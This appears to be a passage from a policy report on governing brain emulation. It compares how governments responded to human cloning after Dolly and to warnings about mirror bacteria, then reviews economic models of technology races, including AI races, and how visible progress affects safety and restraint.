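Ian Wilmut and colleagues at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, took cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and fused them with eggs whose nuclei they had removed. Of 277 fused eggs, 29 grew into embryos good enough to implant, and one became a lamb, Dolly. She was born in July 1996, but the team kept her birth quiet until a journal was ready to publish the paper. *The Observer* broke the story on 23 February 1997. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Executive summary of cloning human beings* gives that date as the moment when human cloning moved closer to a real scientific possibility.

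Biologists had cloned mammals before Dolly, but from embryo cells. As the National Bioethics Advisory Commission explained, the new discovery was that the nucleus of an adult cell could be "reprogrammed". If the same method worked in people, somebody could make a genetic copy of any living adult.

Officials did not need to understand cell biology to see how a clinic might try to clone a human. Sheep and humans are both mammals, and fertility clinics had been collecting human eggs and implanting embryos for almost twenty years. The step from sheep to human also looked shorter than it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research* reported that Clinton was responding to news of two cloned monkeys in Oregon as well as to Dolly. Those monkeys came from embryo cells, so they were little evidence that anyone could clone an adult primate.

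### From a funding ban to a treaty

On 24 February, the day after the story broke, Clinton asked the bioethics commission to report within 90 days, according to the Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation* (1998). Without waiting for the report, he cut off federal money on 4 March through the White House's *Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) and asked private scientists to hold back voluntarily.

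American law already restricted research on human embryos, but Seachrist reported in BioWorld that officials had found gaps. The restrictions did not clearly cover embryos meant for implantation and did not bind every agency. The new ban closed those gaps without stopping any work. Palca (1997), in *Clinton And Cloning*, called it pre-emptive because no federal project to clone humans existed.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) reached the president on 9 June, two weeks late. Clinton (1997) welcomed its unanimous conclusion that trying to clone a person would be unacceptably dangerous to the child and morally unacceptable to society. The same day, he asked Congress for a legal ban that would also bind private laboratories, in *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (Clinton, 1997). According to EBSCO's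 *Clinton Rejects Federal Support for Human Cloning*, the proposed ban would last five years.

Some critics thought this far too weak. Pat Mooney, whose campaign group is now called the ETC Group, complained that the commission wanted to stop people from implanting cloned embryos but not from creating them. Others thought a ban on creating them would hold back medicine. Congress could not settle that disagreement and has never passed a federal ban. California passed its own in 1997, and other states followed.

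International bodies also moved quickly. In May 1997, the World Health Organization's assembly declared the cloning of people unacceptable, and UNESCO's member states did the same in November. Neither text was binding. The first binding agreement was the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, which opened for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998 and took effect on 1 March 2001, once five countries had ratified it.

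The protocol came quickly partly because it was narrow. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* describes cloning cells in the laboratory as fully acceptable and leaves the use of embryo cells to a later protocol on embryo protection, which never appeared. Ratification was also uneven. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* lists no ratification by Denmark, which signed on the first day, and a 2015 ratification by Bosnia and Herzegovina.

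Britain, where Dolly was born, didn't sign. A health department spokeswoman told Laurance, of *The Independent*, that British law already prohibited human reproductive cloning, and a minister gave the UK Parliament much the same assurance in 1999. In November 2001 the High Court ruled otherwise, because the 1990 law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which Dolly's method skips. Parliament passed a new ban within three weeks, but until then Britain had no clear law against human reproductive cloning. Higher courts later overturned the ruling.

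Other countries took longer. Japan banned human reproductive cloning in 2000. France, which had thought its older law was sufficient, passed an explicit ban in 2004. China issued guidelines against it in 2003 but did not make implanting a cloned embryo a crime until 2021.

### The treaty that became a declaration

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against cloning people. Hardly any government objected to that aim. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban all human cloning, including making cloned embryos for research, which some scientists hoped would provide replacement tissue for patients. Britain, China and several other countries with ambitious stem-cell programmes refused to accept the wider ban. In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

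The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, China, France and South Korea voted against it, although all four opposed cloning people.

South Korea had a particular reason to protect research cloning. In 2004 Hwang Woo-suk, a scientist in Seoul, announced stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The government funded him generously and named him "supreme scientist", and the post office issued a stamp honouring the work. His results turned out to be fraudulent, but the government's enthusiasm shows how differently a state can treat cloning once it promises cures and national prestige.

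This split is more useful for thinking about emulation than the original ban. Governments agreed within months to forbid a use of cloning they didn't want, then failed for four years to agree on another use that some of them supported.

### Cloned dogs and monkeys, but no cloned people

Scientists have since cloned more than twenty species of mammal, including mice, cattle, pigs, cats, horses and camels. Hwang's laboratory cloned a dog in 2005, and that result was genuine. Companies now sell clones of dead pets.

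Primates were much harder to clone. In January 2018 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' neuroscience institute in Shanghai announced two cloned macaques, nearly 21 years after the news about Dolly. The team had implanted 79 embryos in 21 females. The donor cells came from a fetus, and two monkeys cloned from adult cells in the same experiment died soon after birth. The institute's director was Muming Poo, who now leads China's effort to map primate brains. The team made the monkeys partly to study brain disease in genetically identical animals.

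In 2013 researchers in Oregon grew cloned human embryos long enough to extract stem cells, but implanted none. No one has verified the birth of a cloned person. A company called Clonaid announced the birth of a clone in December 2002, but never let independent scientists test the supposed clone's DNA.

Dolly therefore gave governments plenty of time. Anyone who understood the announcement could see that human cloning might follow, but unsolved technical problems kept it years away. Officials in 1997 could not have known that the problems would last so long, and their own rules caused some of the delay. Respectable laboratories didn't try to produce a cloned baby, so the 29 years without one reflect restraint as well as technical difficulty. If governments responded to a working mouse emulation by funding a human one, they would lose the extra time that restraint provided with cloning.

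### A warning about something nobody had made

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these molecules. It should work as well as an ordinary bacterium by itself, but the danger comes from how it would interact with other living things.

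*Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, warns that mirror bacteria could, in the worst case, spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. To produce many kinds of antibody, for example, the body first cuts a germ's proteins into pieces, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut. A mirror bacterium that got into the blood through a small wound might therefore multiply unchecked. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could still find food, because some common bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

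The paper came out on 12 December 2024, with a 299-page technical report (AAI, 2025). The paper's 38 authors included scientists in China, India, Japan, Europe and the United States. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had started out sceptical of the danger. They concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They asked funders to refuse such work and proposed preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Under their proposals, research on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, would continue.

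The warnings about mirror bacteria came early. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives a range of ten to thirty years. The idea that mirror life might be dangerous dates from at least 1992. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) quoted a letter to *Science* from that year, which said that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and urged anyone hoping to make it to think carefully first.

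Few people acted on that letter. The science writer Tom Ireland reports in *Danger in the mirror* (2026) that as late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work. Also in 2019, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity risks, including mirror life. The 2024 warning came partly from that funder's decision to look for such risks.

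Cloning has a similar early history. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, warned in 1971 that human cloning was coming and called for international discussion. Governments did little about it until scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep. Mirror bacteria are unusual because officials began to act without a comparable demonstration, though they had a detailed analysis from the people best placed to create the bacteria.

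### Two years of meetings

In February 2025 scientists, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering fifty years earlier. Participants signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In June nearly a hundred experts discussed mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies followed.

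Official advisers mostly agreed with the warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's central biosafety committee independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers said that mirror life could be catastrophic for humanity, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In November 2025, Renaissance Philanthropy published its reasons for refusing to fund mirror organisms, and several other American funders made similar commitments. Britain's UKRI did not go as far, but it added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone might misuse.

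The first government prohibition on creating mirror organisms that is enforced through funding seems to be the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. The policy mainly bars federal money for experiments that make germs more dangerous, and a footnote extends the bar to creating mirror organisms. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the policy acknowledges that a complete ban would need new legislation. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

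The American policy may also make one part of the scientists' plan harder. Adamala and colleagues wanted any research on defences against mirror bacteria to be open and international, so that countries would trust it. The policy bars federal funding for life-sciences research in "countries of concern", which usually include China. It does not forbid all collaboration, but joint experiments in a Chinese laboratory would need another source of money.

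Scientists also disagree about where to stop. A ribosome is the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also solve one of the harder problems in building a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one but could accept it if people promised never to put it in a cell. As with cloned embryos for research, it is harder to agree on a ban when the banned work is more useful.

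A few dissenters doubt that prohibition is the right way to think about mirror life. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a commentary by the organisers of one workshop, who want to treat mirror life as a "learning technology". The evidence is also incomplete. Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but nobody has properly tested how well an immune system would detect them. Fady wants those experiments done next, and they would not require making a mirror bacterium.

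Negotiation between governments has barely begun. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists members that include Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated a nuclear arms treaty with Russia for the United States, and George Gao, a former head of China's disease control agency. The members serve as individuals and will publish recommendations, which no state has to follow. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many people in government and science think it is too early for rules, but that nobody has said which signs would show it was time.

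### Counting the years

The table counts time from the day each warning became news. Counting from Watson's essay would add 26 years to the cloning column, and counting from the 1992 letter would add 32 years to the mirror bacteria column.

| | Human cloning | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | 23 February 1997 | 12 December 2024 |
| First national rule | 9 days | 19 months |
| First binding international agreement opens | Under 11 months | None after two years |
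| That agreement takes effect | 4 years | – |
| Worldwide declaration by the UN General Assembly | 8 years, non-binding | None after two years |
| Worldwide binding treaty | None after 29 years | None after two years |

National rules on cloning came faster, even though mirror bacteria threaten far more people. Photographs of Dolly probably helped, since mirror chemistry is harder to explain and can't be shown on television. Clinton could also act alone, by memorandum. A treaty takes longer because governments have to agree on the text and each parliament then has to vote to ratify it.

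These figures are probably close to the minimum for emulation. If a human emulation came ten to twenty years after a mouse one, a regional treaty as fast as Europe's would be ready in time, but a worldwide declaration as slow as the UN's could take up most of a ten-year gap. If AI cut the gap to months, only a national measure like Clinton's could be ready. An agreement on emulation would also need inspections of laboratories in other countries, which neither the cloning protocol nor the American funding rules provide for.

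Governments might move faster on brain emulation than they did on cloning. The UN could spend years arguing about cloning because no cloned babies appeared in the meantime. Heads of government would give more time to a technology that might shift the balance of power, but they would also pay more attention to what they could lose by signing an agreement to restrict it.

### Giving up what nobody needed

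A cloned soldier would take about eighteen years to grow up and would know nothing that the original knew. The clone would be about as useful to an army as an identical twin of the original, raised later by someone else. Governments therefore gave up almost nothing by renouncing the cloning of people, whereas renouncing emulation could mean giving up an enormous workforce of copies that are already trained.

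Mirror bacteria are only a little more tempting. The Carnegie Endowment finds that by most accounts they lack substantial benefits, and companies can make mirror molecules by other means. An army could in theory want them as a weapon, and RAND has studied a scenario in which political tension drives a country to develop a new biological weapon. But a weapon nobody could contain would probably kill the attacker's own people and crops, so each government has a reason not to build one even if it distrusts the others.

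The consequences of cheating also differ. A country that secretly clones a child doesn't weaken its rivals, so they have little need to check, but if it secretly emulates its best weapons designers, its rivals may be in serious danger. This is the main reason the restraint after Dolly is weak evidence that governments would hold back from emulation. The research-cloning dispute, where some states did see a benefit, points towards deadlock.

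Brain emulation researchers would also find restraint harder than mirror-life researchers did. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum essay, describes mirror life as a minor subfield without much money, and its leading researchers could give up making mirror life and still work on mirror drugs. Brain emulation is a small field too, so organising an appeal for restraint would be easy enough. But many of its researchers chose it because they want emulations to exist, and no harmless substitute for a human emulation would satisfy them.

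A limited agreement looks more realistic. At a 2026 meeting on mirror biology run by the Geneva foundation GESDA, its adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few clear red lines instead of a sweeping framework (*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). For emulation, states might agree never to scan a person without consent, or not to run a human emulation until the same method had passed tests in animals. An honest government would give up very little by accepting the first rule. The second would be harder to get because it would delay the leading country somewhat.

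The wording of a rule on emulation would matter as much as wording did to the British courts. The American policy on high-risk biology mostly does not cover purely computational research, which makes sense when the danger is a living germ. An emulation rule copied from it would cover tissue laboratories and microscopes but miss modelling, the easiest part to hide.

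## What race models say about visible progress

If a laboratory published a working mouse emulation, governments would race or hold back depending partly on what they learned about each other from the news. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races in which competitors can see all, some or none of their rivals' progress. These models cover patents, weapons and AI rather than brains, but they help explain why the same announcement could calm one pair of rivals and alarm another.

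### Three effects of a milestone

If a laboratory in country A emulates a mouse, officials in country B who read about it learn that emulating a mammal is possible and that A is ahead. The first lesson makes B keener to try, and the second makes it less keen because it is now less likely to win. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir) calls these the encouragement effect and the competition effect. Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991) had already described both effects on firms, and summed up the encouragement effect as "If you can do that, why not me?"

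Which effect is stronger depends on what B's officials believed beforehand. If they already knew that emulation was possible, they mostly learn that they are losing. If they doubted it, they may now decide to start. Suppose they reason like the earlier analyst, whose confidence that scientists could model a mammal's brain rose from 10 to 85 percent after a mouse emulation. Suppose also that the announcement cuts B's chance of winning a race from 50 to 20 percent. B's overall chance of success rises from 5 percent (0.1 × 0.5) to 17 percent (0.85 × 0.2), so a programme looks more than three times as likely to succeed even though B has fallen behind. The announcement would discourage B only if it cut B's chance of winning a race below about 6 percent.

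Publishing the method, as the French did with their neutron count in 1939, also narrows the gap, because B gets the result as well as the news. Open results may also speed up everyone's progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) argues this and tests it on a series of programming contests, in which the early contests were fully open and later ones hid all solutions for the first two days. It also argues that access to the current best solution gives an advantage in improving on it.

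A leader that understands this may keep quiet about its progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) examines when a competitor in a two-stage race does best to delay or conceal its halfway result.

### How much safety a lead can buy

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race to build AI, and they think the model also suits other races in which the winner gains a large advantage. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks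 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − d to the laggard, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard overtakes if

s − d > (1 − e)s, or s > d/e

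The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves a four-in-five chance of disaster. If it tried 0.3, the laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.2. That would give the laggard an expected payoff of almost 0.2, compared with 0.15 for staying behind. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to one in five. A lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

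The paper compares this public case with a private case, in which each team knows only its own capability, and a no-information case, in which teams don't know any capability, including their own. The model draws each capability at random between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

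| Enmity and μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are low. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore too strong, as the top row shows and the paper later acknowledges. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams being close in capability, however strong they are. As μ rises, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than closely matched pairs do, so public knowledge loses its advantage.

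In the no-information case, teams don't know even their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Brain emulation is in much the same state now, because nobody knows how hard modelling will be. A working mouse emulation would remove much of that uncertainty and so end the no-information case, which is the safest in the model.

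### When luck can beat a lead

In that model the highest score always wins, which is a lot to assume about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 62 percent if m is 5 and 73 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the earlier model.

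When the model includes luck, public information is usually safer than private information unless m is high. In the paper's main example (enmity of 0.9), the switch comes at m = 6. Below that, cutting corners adds too little to a state's chance of winning to be worth the risk, and evenly matched rivals that can see each other both become much more careful. Rivals that can't see each other adjust more slowly, because a weak state still expects to be behind and takes risks to compensate.

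Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | American and Soviet long-range missiles: high risk |
| Public capabilities | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles, the Soviet Union had 4, and American officials knew it. The paper attributes the American build-up to the earlier false belief. That belief may explain the first 40 missiles, but the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, long after it had learned that it was ahead. The missile case therefore fits the model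 only in part, and the paper's four cases can't test the model because the researchers picked them to illustrate it.

The paper also argues that races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra million dollars would help. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how much longer the bomb would take. If emulation follows the same course, openness should do more good during worm and fly research than after a mouse emulation.

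### Spending when rivals are level

Competitors can respond to a rival by cutting corners or by spending more. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985; journal version 1987) models a race between two firms in which the first to complete two equally difficult stages wins a prize. Each firm can always see which stage the other has reached, and chooses how fast to work. Working faster raises its chance of a breakthrough, but costs rise more steeply than speed.

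As an invented example, suppose that the prize is worth $100 billion and that both sides discount the future at 10 percent a year. Suppose also that a programme with a success rate of 10 percent a year costs $1 billion annually, and that doubling the success rate quadruples the cost. The model's equations then give the following annual spending.

| Stage of the race | Spending by each side | Total |
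|---|---|---|
| Neither has reached the milestone | $2.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| One has reached it | Leader $7.0 billion, follower $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Both have reached it | $12.9 billion | $25.8 billion |

When one side reaches the milestone, it speeds up and the other slows down. When the follower catches up, total spending triples because a level rival has more to gain from the final breakthrough than a leader does. In the example, leading is already worth $47 billion, so winning adds $53 billion. Being level is worth only $28 billion, so winning adds $72 billion.

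The exact figures depend on the invented inputs, but Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always outspends the follower and that both speed up if the follower draws level. How each side reacts when one first pulls ahead is less certain. If staying in the race is expensive, the follower may give up, and the leader may then relax. The follower never spent more after falling behind in their simulations, though Grossman and Shapiro show that this could happen. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, finds the same basic pattern in a model of states developing a new weapon.

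If the leader in this example publishes everything it needed to reach the milestone, both sides move to the bottom row. The leader's position falls from $47 billion to $28 billion, and the follower's rises from $4 billion to $28 billion. The follower gains more than the leader loses, so firms could agree on a fee for sharing the result. A government that feared its rival would probably refuse to sell. But academic scientists publish to get credit and grants, and they don't bear the $19 billion loss.

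A follower that spends less is not necessarily safer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which an unsafe option let them go faster. Those who had fallen behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A ministry that is losing might similarly cut its budget and its ethics reviews in the same year, although the players were not ministers and no lives depended on their choices.

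### Why states might fail to restrain a race

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) considers whether governments could slow the development of software as intelligent as people, including brain emulations. Some writers had called for regulation to allow time for safety work. Others replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and often pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

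Shulman and Armstrong give several reasons why restraint would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A disaster would hurt every country, while the benefits of being first would go mostly to one, so each government has a reason to accept too much risk. The governments least worried about the danger would tend to take the lead. Each small advance would also bring economic and medical benefits, which makes an early ban unpopular. States can punish a country that breaks a nuclear agreement, but a country that secretly developed AI might become too powerful to punish.

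Their reasons apply unevenly to emulation. An emulation that ran only at human speed and cost thousands of dollars an hour wouldn't protect a cheat from sanctions, but a million fast copies might. The early benefits of emulation also look smaller, since a mouse emulation would help medical researchers but earn far less than a partly capable AI does.

Shulman and Armstrong also see a stronger motive to reach an agreement than in the nuclear case. Countries have lived with rivals' nuclear weapons since 1949 because deterrence works, whereas a rival's AI could threaten them as soon as it existed. An agreement could replace the race with slower, more careful development and share the benefits among all the powers. They suggest that enforcement might be easier if early AI systems gave some countries a decisive advantage that they could use to impose safety rules. But the winners would then be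 the enforcers, so this prospect would be unlikely to persuade a country that expected to lose.

Other models disagree about when states could reach an agreement. Koubi finds that treaties limiting weapons research are possible only at the start of a race, before any major breakthrough. If that holds for brain emulation, governments that wait until someone has emulated a mouse brain will be too late to agree on a treaty.

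Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable. The firms can sustain restraint by each threatening to race if the other does.

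That threat works only if the firms can see each other's progress. A firm whose progress stays hidden for a while can build a lead before its rival responds, so at moderate risk, restraint lasts only if progress becomes visible soon enough. This usefully corrects *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information can only help or hurt a race already under way. Once rivals can make and enforce a bargain, visible progress also lets each check that the other is keeping to it. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China over AI.

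*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the laggard in a race promises not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In a race to emulate the human brain, the leader might offer findings about dementia from its mouse model if the laggard agreed not to scan a human brain. The laggard would want assurance that the leader wasn't about to scan one either.

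### A mouse emulation in three settings

Suppose first that A is the only country near a mouse emulation, and that its laboratory publishes test results but not the model. Under the formula d/e, A has room to be careful, and in Grossman and Shapiro's model, B spends less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But these results apply to a country that is already racing. If B had no programme because it thought emulation was impossible, the announcement could prompt it to start one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model in which a larger gap makes a race riskier when enmity is high.

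A clear lead in emulating mice may also be a poor guide to who will emulate a human first. If B has more microscopes and its modellers can work out the method from the published test results, B may actually be ahead. Each government could then believe it was behind, roughly as the United States did in the missile race.

If A and B announce working mouse emulations within a few months of each other, both learn that emulation is possible, and neither has a reason to give up. This is the bottom row of the spending table, where d/e is close to zero. The danger depends on the work that remains. If researchers still have to find out how human neurons differ from a mouse's, luck will matter a great deal, and seeing each other's progress should make both sides more careful. If they mostly need to scan a much larger brain, money buys microscopes fairly directly, so the race is decisive and visibility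 makes it more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's model also applies best to two evenly matched rivals, so this case could lead to mutual restraint as well as to the fiercest race.

Finally, if A publishes the model, the code and the method, every country with good laboratories reaches the same stage, which shortens the lead and adds competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 1, the best team's average lead over the next best is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At e = 0.5, those leads allow safety levels of about 0.67 and 0.33.

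But sharing can also reduce enmity, and the same paper recommends reducing enmity to lower the risk. A country that expects to have its own emulations soon after its rival does loses less by coming second. If e fell from 0.5 to 0.1, even a lead of 0.1 would allow complete safety. Openness therefore helps if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. It would probably do so among countries that already trust each other. Hostile countries would receive the data long before they came to trust each other, and Eckersley and Sandberg's worry about stolen computing power would remain.

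### Where the models fit brain research badly

All of these models except the contest designers' start with competitors who have already decided the prize is worth pursuing. No government is known to be racing to emulate a human brain, so the most important decision is whether to enter. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model takes entry and budgets as given, and point out that most states have never had a nuclear weapons programme. The prize may also become less valuable during the race, because AI will probably provide a digital workforce before brain emulation does.

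The models also reduce a country's position to one number or one stage, but a country could lead in scanning while trailing in modelling. Nobody could calculate d for the United States and China today. Grossman and Shapiro's two equal stages don't fit either, because getting from a mouse brain to a human brain could take decades of work or very little.

The AI models' assumption about disaster may be the one that fits brain emulation least. In those models a disaster hurts everyone, which is why a laggard will sometimes let a careful leader win. If an emulation project goes wrong, the most likely victims are the emulated person and anyone whose brain was scanned without proper consent. A rival government loses nothing from that, and the government responsible may not lose much either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors who face little risk themselves always race. Governments would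 have a more selfish reason to be careful if the state itself were in danger, for example if someone could steal and copy an emulated weapons designer.
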